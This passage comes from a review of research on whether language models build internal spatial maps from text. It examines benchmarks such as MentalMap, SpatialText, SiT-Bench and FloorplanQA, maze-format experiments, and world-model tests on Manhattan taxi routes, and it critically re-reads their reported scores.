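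The thirteen models ranged from SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The researchers asked for either a direct answer or step-by-step reasoning. They left models trained specifically for long reasoning to future work, so the results don't show the limits of current AI.

The questions form six levels. These are the English scores of three models, in percent:

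| Level | What the questions cover | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Facts about single objects | 89.2 | 80.7 | 76.4 |
| L1 | Relations to one reference object | 82.7 | 98.9 | 74.6 |
| L2 | Relations among several objects | 52.3 | 42.8 | 48.5 |
| L3 | Viewpoints and directions | 26.4 | 28.7 | 18.9 |
| L4 | What changes after an action | 56.9 | 70.6 | 41.0 |
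| L5 | Writing out a scene graph | 71.0 | 87.5 | 73.8 |

Pan and colleagues call the low point at L3 a "universal cliff" between recalling facts and constructing something new. They write that DeepSeek-V4-Flash falls from about 89% to about 23%, but their tables give 26.4% for the lower figure. They also report that whenever a model scored above 40% at L0, its L3 score was less than half its L0 score. Their tables contain at least three exceptions. In Korean, for example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 41.4% at L0 and 29.4% at L3.

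The decline also starts before any change of viewpoint. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 30 points between L1 and L2 and another 26 between L2 and L3. Gemma 3 27B lost 56 points at L2 and only 14 at L3. These models already had serious trouble combining relations among several objects, the skill that StepGame tests. The partial recovery at L4 and L5 is hard to interpret because those levels use different tasks, and L5 gives partial credit.

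The structured text helps to rule out the explanation that the models had trouble with the language of the descriptions. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on L0, which tests finding facts, from 76.4% to 94.7%. But the model's score on L3, which tests working out viewpoints, was 16.0%, slightly lower than in English. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also did slightly worse at L3 with structured text.

Language affected scores less at L3 than at the other levels. Averaged over all six levels and nine of the models, scores were about 25 points lower in Arabic than in English, and 20 points lower in Thai. At L3, the models did poorly in every language, and their average for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (16.8%) was slightly higher than for English, Spanish and German (14.8%).

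### What the viewpoint score contains

L3 is an average over five tasks. One is to convert directions in the house into directions from a viewpoint, and another is to do the reverse. Two more involve rotation and a shift of viewpoint. The fifth, the rotation check, is a yes-or-no question about a rotation.

Qwen2.5-7B scored 90% on the rotation check in English, 16.7% in Arabic and between 0% and 3.3% in the other six languages. Pan and colleagues take this to mean that the model was matching patterns in English. The scores near zero suggest a further problem, because guessing on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions should give about 50%. A model can score near zero if it always gives the same answer and nearly all the correct answers are the opposite, or if the scoring program can't read its answers.

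SmolLM2's scores support the same conclusion. This very weak model got 100% on the rotation check in Arabic and Thai but 0% in English and four other languages. It seems very unlikely that it could rotate a room in Thai but not in English. A lopsided answer key would better explain the pattern, perhaps combined with answers that the program misread.

The check doesn't explain the whole drop, though. When Pan and colleagues left it out, L3 scores fell by an average of three points and stayed below half the L0 score in 69 of 72 combinations of model and language.

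Other L3 tasks also gave strange results. When models answered the English rotation task directly, GPT-4o scored 1.9% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0%, but the much smaller Gemma 2 9B scored 36.7%. Random guessing would score about 25% if the possible answers were four directions. Scores near zero could mean that the models consistently turned the wrong way, but they could also result from a different convention for "clockwise" or a strict answer format.

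Written reasoning had opposite effects on different models. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's L3 score from 10.2% to 42.7%, and the 26.4% in the table is the average of the two. When the model answered directly, it scored 50.0% on the rotation check, 1.1% on converting a view to a direction in the house and 0% on rotation. Since its average across all five tasks was only 10.2%, it must have scored about 0% on the other two.

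Qwen2.5-7B scored 16 points lower at L3 when it reasoned in writing than when it answered directly. A change in how it answered the yes-or-no questions in the rotation check could account for the whole loss, because that task alone contributed 18 points to its direct score (90% divided by five tasks). The drop therefore may not mean that reasoning made it worse at tracking the layout.

### Naming objects and relations

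At L5, the model writes out a scene graph, which lists objects and the links between them. Pan and colleagues scored objects and links separately with F1, which penalises both missing and invented items. All thirteen models did better on objects. In English, Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.4 out of 100 on objects and 53.1 on links, while GPT-4o scored 96.8 and 88.2. Qwen3.5-Flash scored almost the same on both, at 98.7 and 98.4.

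Some gap is expected, because a link counts as correct only if the model names both objects and their relation correctly. Some models also failed to follow the required format. Mistral 7B produced usable output 70.4% of the time when it answered directly but only 7.3% when it was told to reason first.

A good L5 score would not show that a model had a map of the house. The links record containment, such as which object is in which cupboard or drawer, but not whether the cupboard is north of the sink, so a model could reproduce every link without representing how the rooms are arranged.

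### Did people really score zero?

Pan and colleagues also ran a small human study with at least three native speakers of each language. Participants scored 0% at L3 in all eight languages and averaged 41% at L4, with little variation between languages. The researchers conclude that the L3 drop comes from a limit of working memory that affects anyone handling a layout through text alone.

The appendix gives reasons to doubt this. Participants typed an answer to each question or "skip", with no time limit. The description stayed on screen with the question, so they didn't have to memorise the room. But they could not take notes or draw, so they had to do any rotation in their heads. The sample was deliberately skewed towards harder questions, and a skipped question counted as wrong. A score of zero could therefore partly reflect people giving up.

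Skipped questions do not easily explain the 0% human score on the rotation checks, which were part of the human L3 sample. Pan and colleagues say that all the skipped questions were either conversions between viewpoints or L4 questions about several events. If so, people answered the rotation checks and got every one wrong. A memory limit should push accuracy on yes-or-no questions towards 50%, not 0%. With a balanced answer key, ten random guesses would all be wrong about once in a thousand attempts, but the exact odds here are unknown because Pan and colleagues don't say how many rotation checks people answered.

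All eight language versions share the same underlying scenes and correct answers, so a mistake in the answer key or in the definition of a direction would affect them all equally. Pan and colleagues argue that the identical collapse in all eight rules out a problem with any one language. It doesn't rule out a shared mistake, so the agreement between languages isn't enough to support the memory explanation.

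A score of zero is also surprising given earlier research. Taylor and Tversky's readers could answer questions from memory, from a viewpoint that the text had not used. Their texts were written to be coherent, and the house descriptions may be much harder to follow, but that would more likely lead to low scores than to no correct answers at all.

The researchers plan to let people and models take notes, and predict that models' L3 scores will rise to 35–50%. That would test the memory explanation, especially if people first checked the answer key by solving the questions with a floor plan in front of them. Until then, people's scores of zero are better evidence of a problem with the questions or scoring than of a limit that people and models share.

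### Descriptions in different frames of reference

A frame of reference determines what words such as "left" and "north" are relative to. Linguists often distinguish relative frames ("the cup is to my left"), absolute frames ("the cup is to the north") and intrinsic frames ("the cup is in front of the toaster", meaning the toaster's own front). MentalMap includes all three, but Pan and colleagues do not report separate scores for them.

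*SpatialText* (Jiang, Qin and Li, 2026), a benchmark released in March, compares frames of reference. People wrote descriptions of about 100 photographs of bedrooms, living rooms, dining rooms, kitchens and classrooms. Some descriptions were egocentric, a category that here includes positions relative to an object's own front. Others were allocentric, and a hybrid group mixed compass directions with observer-based ones. The models answered 485 questions about the descriptions. Seven of the eight models in the main table had between 7 and 12 billion parameters, and the eighth, DeepSeek-V3.2, was a large model included for comparison.

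DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 88.7% on allocentric descriptions, 76.4% on hybrid ones and 58.7% on egocentric ones. These totals are not a fair comparison because each group had a different mix of questions. It is fairer to compare questions of the same kind:

| DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy | Egocentric | Allocentric |
|---|---|---|
| Finding stated facts | 92.9% (14 questions) | 93.6% (47 questions) |
| Relations between objects | 42.9% (28 questions) | 89.3% (56 questions) |

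The model found facts equally well in both frames but did poorly at relating objects to each other in the egocentric descriptions. Six of the seven smaller models also did much better on allocentric relations than on egocentric ones. There were only 28 egocentric questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but chance probably doesn't explain all of it.

Ambiguity might explain some of it. "Left of the bed" could mean the left side for someone lying in it or for someone looking at it from the doorway. If the answer key uses one reading and the model uses the other, the model would be marked wrong for a reasonable answer. "North of the bed" is less ambiguous.

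Jiang and colleagues call changing perspective the most significant hurdle for models, but their results only partly support this. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 86.3% on questions about changes of perspective and 74.6% on static relations. Four of the eight models did better on changes of perspective than on static relations. The egocentric descriptions had no questions about changes of perspective, so these scores only cover texts that give at least some fixed directions. Having those directions may matter more than whether the question involves a change of perspective.

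#### The "bed-north" error

Jiang and colleagues describe a mistake in which a person lies on their back with their head to the north, and the model gives west as the direction to their left. The right answer is east. A person standing and facing south has east on their left, and this doesn't change when they lie back with their head to the north.

West would be correct for someone standing and facing north, which is probably more common in text. Jiang and colleagues infer that models pair "left" with "west" by default, without accounting for which way the body is turned. Elsewhere in the paper, they use the same name for a different mistake, in which models assume that a bed faces north or lines up with a main wall whatever the description says. They don't report how often either mistake happens.

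Questions in which the person's head points south, so that their left really is west, could help show whether a model always pairs "left" with "west" or tries to rotate the body and often gets it wrong. In the first case, the model would get every head-south question right and every head-north question wrong. In the second, it would make mistakes on both.

#### Complete and incomplete layouts

SpatialText also has 80 computer-generated scenes made of coloured shapes in separate blocks. Half the descriptions give enough information to determine the layout, while the others leave out some links, so some relations can't be determined. Jiang and colleagues report that models often did worse with the complete descriptions, and argue that the models reason about pairs of objects without combining them into a whole.

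On flat scenes, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored higher with incomplete descriptions (55.0%) than with complete ones (46.5%), while Qwen3-8B scored higher with complete descriptions (85.5%) than with incomplete ones (80.0%). A weak model that often answered that a relation could not be determined would gain marks only on the incomplete scenes, so it could score higher there even if extra information did not make the layout harder to build. Qwen3-8B's results suggest that some small models can make good use of a complete set of relations.

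### Can models match people at changing viewpoint?

In *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) report one viewpoint task on which a model did about as well as people. Their benchmark, SiT-Bench, released in January, has 3,892 questions in 17 tasks. They turned images of streets, homes, game scenes and robot workspaces into detailed text, often with distances and angles. DeepSeek-R1 then removed questions whose answers were stated too directly in the text or couldn't be worked out from it, and human experts reviewed the rest.

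Nearly all the questions are multiple-choice, and random guessing scores 27.3% overall. Gemini 3 Flash did best of the models, with 59.5% against 74.4% for people. Its results varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Gemini 3 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how a viewer or object moved | 92.8% | 83.0% |
| Changing perspective | 72.7% | 71.2% |
| Mental rotation | 45.0% | 68.0% |
| Working out a scene's layout | 44.5% | 80.0% |
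| Counting objects across several views | 38.9% | 73.4% |
| Writing out a map | 8.3% | 26.8% |

Gemini's score on changing perspective shows that not all language models fail such questions. The format may help. When the text gives distances and angles, the model can work out much of the answer by arithmetic, and the four answer options show what kind of direction is needed. MentalMap requires an exact direction and gives no options. The screening may also have favoured models, because a model judged whether each question could be answered from the text.

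Written reasoning helped here too, but much more with changing perspective than with mental rotation. Qwen3-VL-32B, which can answer with or without a reasoning stage, rose from 30.8% to 59.5% on changing perspective when it reasoned first, but only from 39% to 40% on mental rotation. Qwen3-8B rose from 31.6% to 49.6% on perspective and from 24% to 27% on rotation. So a gain on one kind of viewpoint question doesn't mean that a model can handle changes of viewpoint in general.

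Counting across views is closer to building a map, because a model has to identify when two views contain the same object, much as in loop closure. In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemini's reasoning suggested that a mixer in the middle of the north view might be the same one as at the left of the east view. In other cases, Gemini identified the overlap correctly but added up the objects wrongly, so a wrong count does not necessarily mean that the model failed to match objects across views.

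The map-writing task is to write out the layout as a grid or a structured list. Models almost always failed, with Gemini scoring highest at 8.3%. People scored only 26.8% on it, compared with their average of 74.4% across the benchmark. Either the descriptions don't give enough information to draw the map precisely, or the scoring rejects maps that are roughly right. People presumably form some idea of these scenes and still mostly fail the task, so the low scores can't show that the models had no map.

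## How much depends on the format of the description and on written reasoning?

A model can answer a spatial question from a written layout without building an internal map. The prompt may list which places connect, or the model may write down coordinates as it works. A correct answer then shows that the model can use a written map, but it is weaker evidence of an internal map than a correct answer given without a written one. Researchers have tried to distinguish these cases by giving models the same layout in different formats and by varying how much the models write before they answer.

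### One maze in two formats

Here is a 3 by 3 maze written as a list of connections between cells. Each cell is labeled (row, column), starting from (0,0) at the top left.

```
(1,0)-(1,1)   (0,1)-(0,2)   (2,0)-(2,1)   (0,0)-(1,0)
(1,2)-(2,2)   (0,1)-(1,1)   (1,0)-(2,0)   (0,2)-(1,2)
start (0,0)   end (2,2)
```

Here is the same maze as a drawing, with # for walls and dots for open squares:

```
#######
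#S#...#
#.#.#.#
#...#.#
#.###.#
#...#E#
#######
```

With the list, the solver only has to search. The start connects to (1,0), which leads to (1,1) and (2,0). The branch through (2,0) stops at (2,1), and the branch through (1,1) continues through (0,1), (0,2) and (1,2) to the end. This search uses no geometry and would work just as well if the cells had names like "apple" and "banana".

With the drawing, the solver must first work out what connects to what. A model reads the drawing as one long string, so the square to the right is the next character, but the square below is eight characters later, counting the line break. The drawing also has 7 rows and 7 columns because the walls take up squares. If the answer must use the original cells, the solver has to convert the end from square (5,5) to cell (2,2).

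In either format, cell (2,1) of the maze is next to the end but separated from it by a wall, so a solver that simply heads towards the end gets stuck.

### Four models on the same mazes

*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* compared these two formats on 50 mazes of each size from 5 by 5 to 9 by 9. The models had to give the shortest path between opposite corners, and an answer counted only if it exactly matched the reference path. These are the scores when the prompt told the models to reason first:

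| Model | 5 by 5, list | 5 by 5, drawing | 7 by 7, list | 7 by 7, drawing | 9 by 9, list | 9 by 9, drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 34% | 80% | 16% | 42% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78% | 26% | 60% | 8% | 24% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 30% | 40% | 14% | 24% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini | 30% | 32% | 24% | 16% | 8% | 12% |

The paper reports that Gemini scored 80–86% with lists on the three smallest sizes, although the paper's table shows 78% for 6 by 6. With drawings, Gemini scored 16–34% on those sizes. The paper concludes that models rely on methods tied to one format and do not build robust spatial world models.

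The gap depends on the model and the prompt, though. GPT-5 mini did about equally badly with both formats. The gap reversed when Gemini was prompted for only the path. On 5 by 5 mazes, it then scored 8% with the list and 34% with the drawing. Telling it to reason first raised its list score by 78 points but didn't improve its drawing score.

The drawing scores are also oddly similar. On 5 by 5 mazes, all four models scored between 26% and 34%, even though their list scores ranged from 30% to 86%. The most common failure was to head for the exit and ignore the walls, so perhaps the models all solved the same easy mazes, in which heading straight for the exit works. Or some of the drawings may have been faulty. In the example that the paper prints, walls cut the exit off completely. That may just be a careless illustration, but if some of the test drawings had the same fault, no model could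 have solved them.

The mazes contain loops, so some may have two equally short paths, and only one would count as correct. That would lower the scores in both formats, so it can't explain the gap between them.

The effect of written reasoning is hard to isolate too. A third prompt asked for the path first and an explanation afterwards, and it worked nearly as well as reasoning first. On 5 by 5 lists, Gemini scored 78% this way and DeepSeek scored 80%, compared with DeepSeek's 74% when it reasoned first. An explanation can't help a model find a path it has already written, so either the models worked through the maze before giving the path, or the plain prompt lowered their scores for some other reason. With the plain prompt and the list, Claude scored 0% at every size except 6 by 6, where it scored 28%. It got the same five scores when the prompt included three or five solved examples, which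 looks more like a problem with the form of its answers than with solving the mazes.

### Does sensitivity to format count against a map?

The argument that it does is that if a model turned both versions of the maze into the same internal map, it would face the same search each time, and its accuracy should be about the same. The argument also applies to Yamada and colleagues' four listings of a grid, since GPT-4 scored differently on each.

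The opposing view is that a model has to read a description before it can build a map from it, and some descriptions are harder to read than others. A person who had to read a street plan one character at a time would also make mistakes, even if they could build a good map from a clearer description. On this view, the drawing scores reflect difficulty reading the description, so they don't show whether the model builds a map when it reads the description well.

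Van Noesel (2026), in *Navigating Mazes with Large Language Models*, gave two Google models the same mazes in 11 formats, including lists of connections, cell-by-cell descriptions, character drawings and images. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered without a reasoning stage. The score was the share of the correct path that a model completed before its first mistake. Both models did best with a list of connections in JSON, a common data format, and worst with drawings and images.

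Models often went wrong on the drawings before they began planning a route. On the two larger maze sizes, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the wrong starting cell for 55% of the character drawings, and Flash-Lite did so for all of them. A model that starts in the wrong place will fail however well it can plan. The JSON list was the longest format, so the amount of text doesn't explain the problem.

The format also seemed to affect how the model searched. Van Noesel looked for words in Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning that suggested which search method it was using. With lists, the model more often used terms from standard search algorithms, such as "queue" and "visited". With drawings, it used such algorithms less than 20% of the time and relied more on rules of thumb, such as going down and to the right. If it had worked out the connections from a drawing, it could have run the same search on them, so it probably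 hadn't worked them out.

*Lost in the Grid* (2026) provides similar evidence for images. It compares mazes shown as pictures with mazes written as rows of text, and attributes most of the extra difficulty of pictures to grid indexing, or working out the row and column of each square.

Models can also fail when they read the description accurately. Jiang, Luo and Meng (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, tested three older chat models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The models solved 34% of mazes three to seven cells wide when the text listed the coordinates of the open squares, 27% when it described the maze in words, 15% with a character drawing and 7% with an image. The researchers then used the coordinate list for mazes up to 30 cells wide. At every size, the models listed the open squares in a given row with 92–100% accuracy, but none solved more than 6% of mazes 10 cells wide.

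The models had the facts and could not assemble a route from them. When Jiang, Luo and Meng asked about a single junction in a maze 10 cells wide, the models chose the correct branch 48% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. A route crossed about 5.5 junctions on average, so with independent choices the chance of getting them all right would be:

0.48^5.5 ≈ 0.02

This matches the 2% of mazes that the models solved. They did even worse at junctions when writing out a whole route, choosing correctly only 30% of the time. These results are evidence that the models lack an accurate, usable map, but not proof, because even a model with a perfect map would have to search to find the right branch.

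Difficulty reading the format therefore explains the low scores with drawings fairly well, but it explains the failures on large mazes much less well. A high score with the list doesn't prove that a model has built a map, because the list states which places are connected. The model may be looking up each connection in the prompt when it needs it.

### Do models reuse what they have worked out?

*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* includes two tests of whether a model builds up knowledge of a maze over several questions. Both use the list format. In the first test, a single prompt contains four questions about path lengths, such as whether one cell is closer to a second cell than to a third. The fourth question is identical to the first.

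Gemini and GPT-5 mini mostly worked out the repeated question from scratch. Claude and DeepSeek gave much shorter answers the second time, and Claude sometimes referred to its "previous analysis". The paper compared each model's two explanations using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. On 5 by 5 mazes, the scores were 0.89 for GPT-5 mini, 0.85 for Gemini, 0.40 for Claude and 0.27 for DeepSeek.

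The paper's overall conclusion is that models treat each question independently, but Claude's and DeepSeek's answers don't fit that well. The accuracy figures are more informative:

| Accuracy on the same question | First time, 5 by 5 | Repeated, 5 by 5 | First time, 9 by 9 | Repeated, 9 by 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 98% | 70% | 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 100% | 70% | 42% |
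| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 50% | 84% | 48% | 70% |

Claude scored exactly the same both times at all five maze sizes, which suggests that it repeated its first answers. Those answers were no better than guesses, since guessing would also score about 50%. DeepSeek must have changed its answer on at least a third of the 5 by 5 mazes. A model that consulted one stable map would give the same answer each time, so this inconsistency is evidence against a map. The repeated working is weaker evidence, because someone with a good map might still retrace the route to check it.

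The second test asks three questions about the corners and centre of the maze, and the prompt tells the model that it may reuse earlier calculations. Call the top corners A and B, the bottom corners C and D, and the centre M:

1. Is A closer to M than to B?
2. Is D closer to M than to C?
3. Is B closer to C than to M?

The third question is supposed to be easier for a model that retains information from the first two. Averaged over all maze sizes, Gemini scored 2.6 points higher on it than on the other questions and Claude 1.6 points higher, while GPT-5 mini scored 2.2 points lower and DeepSeek 2.4 points lower.

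These small differences reveal very little, because the questions don't build on each other as the test requires. The first question requires the distances from A to M and B, the second those from D to M and C, and the third those from B to M and C. The last two distances are new, and in a maze with walls the earlier ones don't determine them, so even a model with an excellent memory could gain nothing on the third question.

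On 9 by 9 mazes, GPT-5 mini got only 4% right on each of the three questions, where guessing would give about 50%. Its explanations for different questions were almost identical, with an overlap of 0.99. It seems more likely that the model declined to answer, or gave a stock reply that the scoring program marked wrong, than that it miscalculated nearly every distance.

### Rooms as data and routes in words

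*FloorplanQA* (Rodionov, Eldesokey and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,000 furnished rooms as structured data, giving each object a name, such as "fridge_1", and the coordinates of its corners in metres. Models have to calculate with these positions but don't have to work them out from prose. The questions include how far apart two objects are, whether a table would fit, and how to cross the room while staying 15 centimetres clear of the furniture.

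Rodionov and colleagues tested three models on three kinds of question and found that switching from JSON to XML, which presents the same facts with different punctuation, changed accuracy by no more than about three points. So not every change of format hurts accuracy much. The list and the drawing of a maze differ in more than punctuation, because the list states the connections, while the reader has to work them out from the drawing.

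Swapping the names of objects had a larger effect. The shapes and positions stayed the same, so a model that relied only on the coordinates should have answered as well as before. Accuracy held up on questions about angles and lines of sight. But on questions about how far an object could slide before hitting something, the score of gpt-oss-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, fell from 60.5% to 40.0%. When asked to move a "sofa" that had swapped names with a chair, models sometimes looked for the piece of furniture that seemed most like a sofa, even though the text gave the exact layout.

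The 15 models also did much better on pairs of objects than on whole rooms. In rooms made only of upright rectangles, they averaged 75–95% on distances and angles, but 5–45% on finding the free floor area, the largest empty rectangle or the shortest path. The exception was free area in kitchens, where few objects overlap. Models often counted the same floor twice by adding up the areas of overlapping objects, such as a television and its stand. Token limits also lowered some scores, because DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often reached them before finishing.

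Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Sword, Shield, and Achilles’ Heel*, presented the same facts about each building as plain prose, as a nested outline of regions, rooms and objects, and as clusters of related places. Models with up to 4 billion parameters did better with the outline than with prose in simple buildings, but worse in buildings with ten or more rooms. The largest models, ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5, did best with prose. Clusters gave the worst results for models of every size. The researchers suggest that large models can work out the structure themselves, while small ones need the text to spell it out, until the extra formatting becomes a burden.

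They also compared descriptions that listed the connections between rooms with descriptions that gave only coordinates. Listing connections raised accuracy by 22 to 32 points, for small and large models alike. This effect was larger and more consistent than that of wording. But comparing the two formats isn't quite fair, because two rooms can be close together with no door between them, so coordinates alone may not determine the route.

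In another test, Zhang and colleagues gave two rooms the same name, such as "Bedroom", but kept their separate identifiers and connections. Models with 4 to 32 billion parameters lost about 24% of their accuracy. A model that tracked rooms by their place in the graph should not confuse the two. But if a question named only "the bedroom", it would have no single right answer, and confusing the rooms would be reasonable.

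### Layouts that the model writes down

A model that reasons in writing doesn't have to keep the whole layout in its activations. On the apple walk, it could write:

apple (0,0), banana (0,1), orange (1,1), grape (1,0), then left to (0,0)

The model reads everything it has already written when it produces the next word. To place the grape, it needs only the orange's coordinates and the word "down". To close the loop or say where the grape is relative to the banana, it uses the coordinates it has written. Each step is easy, and the written text stores the layout between steps.

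People do the same with pencil and paper, and it is a real spatial skill, but it isn't an internal map. A researcher could test which one a model relies on by editing its written reasoning, for example by changing the banana's coordinates to (0,5) halfway through. If the model then put the grape five steps below the banana, it would be using the written coordinates. If it still put the grape one step below, its answer would be coming from something other than those coordinates.

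Two prompting methods from 2024 deliberately get models to draw layouts as they reason. Visualization-of-Thought prompts a model to draw the current state in text characters after each step. In Whiteboard-of-Thought, the model writes code that draws a picture, then receives the picture as input. Reasoning models now often write out intermediate states without special instructions.

Written reasoning doesn't always help, as the mixed results on MentalMap showed. A model still has to choose the right calculation. Rodionov and colleagues let GPT-4.1 write and run Python code on the rooms modelled on real interiors. Its accuracy on distances rose from 56% to 99%, but its accuracy on shortest paths fell from 25% to 12.5% because its programs used faulty methods.

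Having a program do the record-keeping can greatly improve a model's success. In one experiment by Jiang, Luo and Meng, a program walked along the corridors, backed out of dead ends and consulted GPT-4o only at junctions. GPT-4o's success on mazes seven cells wide rose from 2% to 94%. When the program no longer backed out of dead ends and the prompt no longer told GPT-4o that it was at a junction, success fell to 8%. Because both changes were made together, either could be responsible for the drop. The 94% success rate still shows that GPT-4o could often make the individual choices when something else kept track of the route.

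### How far does more reasoning go?

*Spatial Competence Benchmark* (Vira and Harris, 2026) tested stronger reasoning models on 22 tasks in geometry, construction and planning. The models had to produce answers that a program could check, such as a set of coordinates or a sequence of moves. Without tools, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 57.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 34.9%. These scores don't measure map-building directly, because most of the tasks are harder than answering questions about a described layout, and some need long calculations.

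The most relevant experiment varied how much the models could write. On the 75 geometry and topology questions, Vira and Harris capped the total output, including reasoning:

| Cap on output | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 tokens | 4% | 12% |
| About 33,000 tokens | 76% | 55% |
| About 65,000 tokens | 73% | 55% |

Nearly all of GPT-5.2's success depended on how much it was allowed to write. It may have used the text to keep track of the layout, but a tight length limit may also have cut it off before it could answer. Doubling the largest length limits brought no further gain. The researchers interpret this plateau as the limit of the models' spatial reasoning, though a few questions that need a different method could also explain it.

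Another model sorted the failed attempts by cause. The most common cause for Claude and Gemini was an answer whose parts made sense on their own but did not fit together. In one task, a model had to draw two lines to divide a square into particular shapes. It reasoned correctly about the number of regions and drew valid lines, but produced a four-sided region where the task called for a five-sided one. GPT-5.2 instead declined the task or returned an empty answer in 68% of its failed attempts without tools, which reveals little about whether it had formed a consistent layout.

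## Do a model's answers fit together as one map?

Two models could each answer 70% of the questions about a layout correctly for different reasons. One might have a single map with a few misplaced objects that cause all its wrong answers. The other might use a separate method for each kind of question, and each method might sometimes fail. Researchers can't distinguish these models by accuracy alone, but they might be able to by examining the models' wrong answers, contradictions between their answers, or the maps they produce when asked.

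### Do wrong answers land near the right place?

When GPT-4 answered a question about a described walk incorrectly, it nearly always named another object from the text. Yamada and colleagues measured the distance between each wrong answer and the right one in two ways. Spatial distance is the smallest number of steps between the two objects on the grid. Temporal distance is how far apart the two objects are in the text, counting from the first mention of the right one. If GPT-4 had mapped the grid, its errors should cluster at short spatial distances.

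Their example uses a 3 by 3 grid:

```
A B C
D E F
G H I
```

The walk visits A, B, C, F, I, H and E, then returns to B, so the right answer is B. These are three of the possible wrong answers:

| Wrong answer | Steps from B on the grid | Places after B in the text |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 1 |
| F | 2 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 5 |

E is directly below B, but the walk reaches it last, so it is close in space and far away in the text. (Yamada and colleagues' diagram gives F a temporal distance of 4, which is the count from F to the end of the walk. Their written definition starts from B's first mention, which gives 2.)

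The researchers collected 1,000 GPT-4 answers for each grid and compared the wrong ones with random picks. On the square grid, GPT-4's wrong answers were one step away from the right object more often than chance, both on the grid and in the text. These two results are hard to separate because the text describes a walk, so objects that are consecutive in the text are always adjacent on the grid. Among errors one step away on the grid, GPT-4 still favoured objects close by in the text. A clearer test would take objects equally far away in the text and check whether GPT-4 more often chose the ones nearer on the grid.

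The near misses are also impossible end points, because an eight-move walk on a square grid always ends an even number of steps from its start. Misreading one direction would put the walker two steps from the correct end point. An error of one step looks more like a skipped move, or a slip to the next object in the text.

On the triangular grid, the spatial distances of GPT-4's errors almost matched those of random picks, while the temporal distances peaked at 1. In 42% of the errors at that peak, GPT-4 had named the starting object. Yamada and colleagues concluded that it had not constructed the triangular grid accurately. On the hexagonal grid, both distances peaked at 2, largely because GPT-4 tended to name the first object when the right answer was the third, so we can't infer anything about the layout from those peaks.

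The best evidence of spatial structure comes from the global descriptions, which listed the grid's nine objects row by row. GPT-4's errors peaked at three and six places along the list from the right object. An object three places away is directly above or below the right one, and an object six places away is two rows away in the same column. GPT-4 was therefore often choosing the right column and the wrong row, even though the text never puts objects from the same column side by side. If it had treated the grid as a plain list, its errors should have become steadily rarer with distance, because eight pairs of objects are one place apart, seven are two apart, and so on down to one pair that is eight apart. Its errors were also spread almost identically across rows and columns.

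These peaks show that GPT-4 used something like rows and columns, but it may not have stored the whole grid, since getting the row number wrong while tracking position would produce the same peaks.

### Contradictions between answers

Suppose a model has read a description of a town and gives these answers to three questions:

- The school is two blocks east of the library.
- The park is one block north of the school.
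- The library is one block south and one block west of the park.

Each answer is plausible alone, and any two of them can be true together. But going from the library to the school, then to the park and back to the library should lead to the starting point, and here it doesn't:

(2, 0) + (0, 1) + (−1, −1) = (1, 0)

No flat layout fits all three answers, so at least one is wrong. Nobody needs an answer key to see this.

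Answers can also be wrong and still fit together. A model that had swapped east and west throughout would put the school two blocks west of the library and the library two blocks east and one south of the park. Both answers would be wrong, but the directions around the loop would still lead back to the starting point, which would be good evidence that the answers came from one source. A contradiction is weaker evidence against a map, because it could also come from a graph with a wrong distance on one link, or from a model that recomputes each answer and sometimes makes mistakes. DeepSeek-Chat may have done the latter when it changed its answers to repeated maze questions.

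*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a general test for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In a city, the state is the current intersection together with the destination. Two routes that lead to the same state should allow the same continuations, and if they lead to different states, at least one continuation should be possible after one route but not the other.

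Checking only the next move isn't enough. The researchers give the example of a version of Connect 4 with 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until all seven columns are full. A model that chooses columns at random will nearly always make a legal move, although it has no information about the board.

#### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained networks from scratch on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, which they represented as a graph of 4,580 intersections. Each example gave a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. The networks never read a description of the city, so any map had to form during training. The experiment is therefore a better guide to how to test for a map than to what a chatbot does with a described room.

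One network learned from shortest routes and another from random walks. To measure compression, the researchers took pairs of routes that led to the same state. They sampled 30 continuations from the network after one route and checked whether the network gave every turn in them at least a 1% probability after the other route. If any turn fell below 1%, the pair scored zero. For pairs of routes that led to different states, distinction recall is the share of the real differences in possible continuations that the network reproduced.

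The researchers also tested detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. The network then had to continue to the destination from there.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 99% |
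| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% replaced | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% replaced | 0% | 74% |

Without detours, 97% of the shortest-route network's answers were the true shortest path in Manhattan. Replacing one turn in ten ruined most of its routes, whereas a driver with a map could have recovered. The network's training data included no departures from the best route, though, so it may have failed partly because the situation was unfamiliar.

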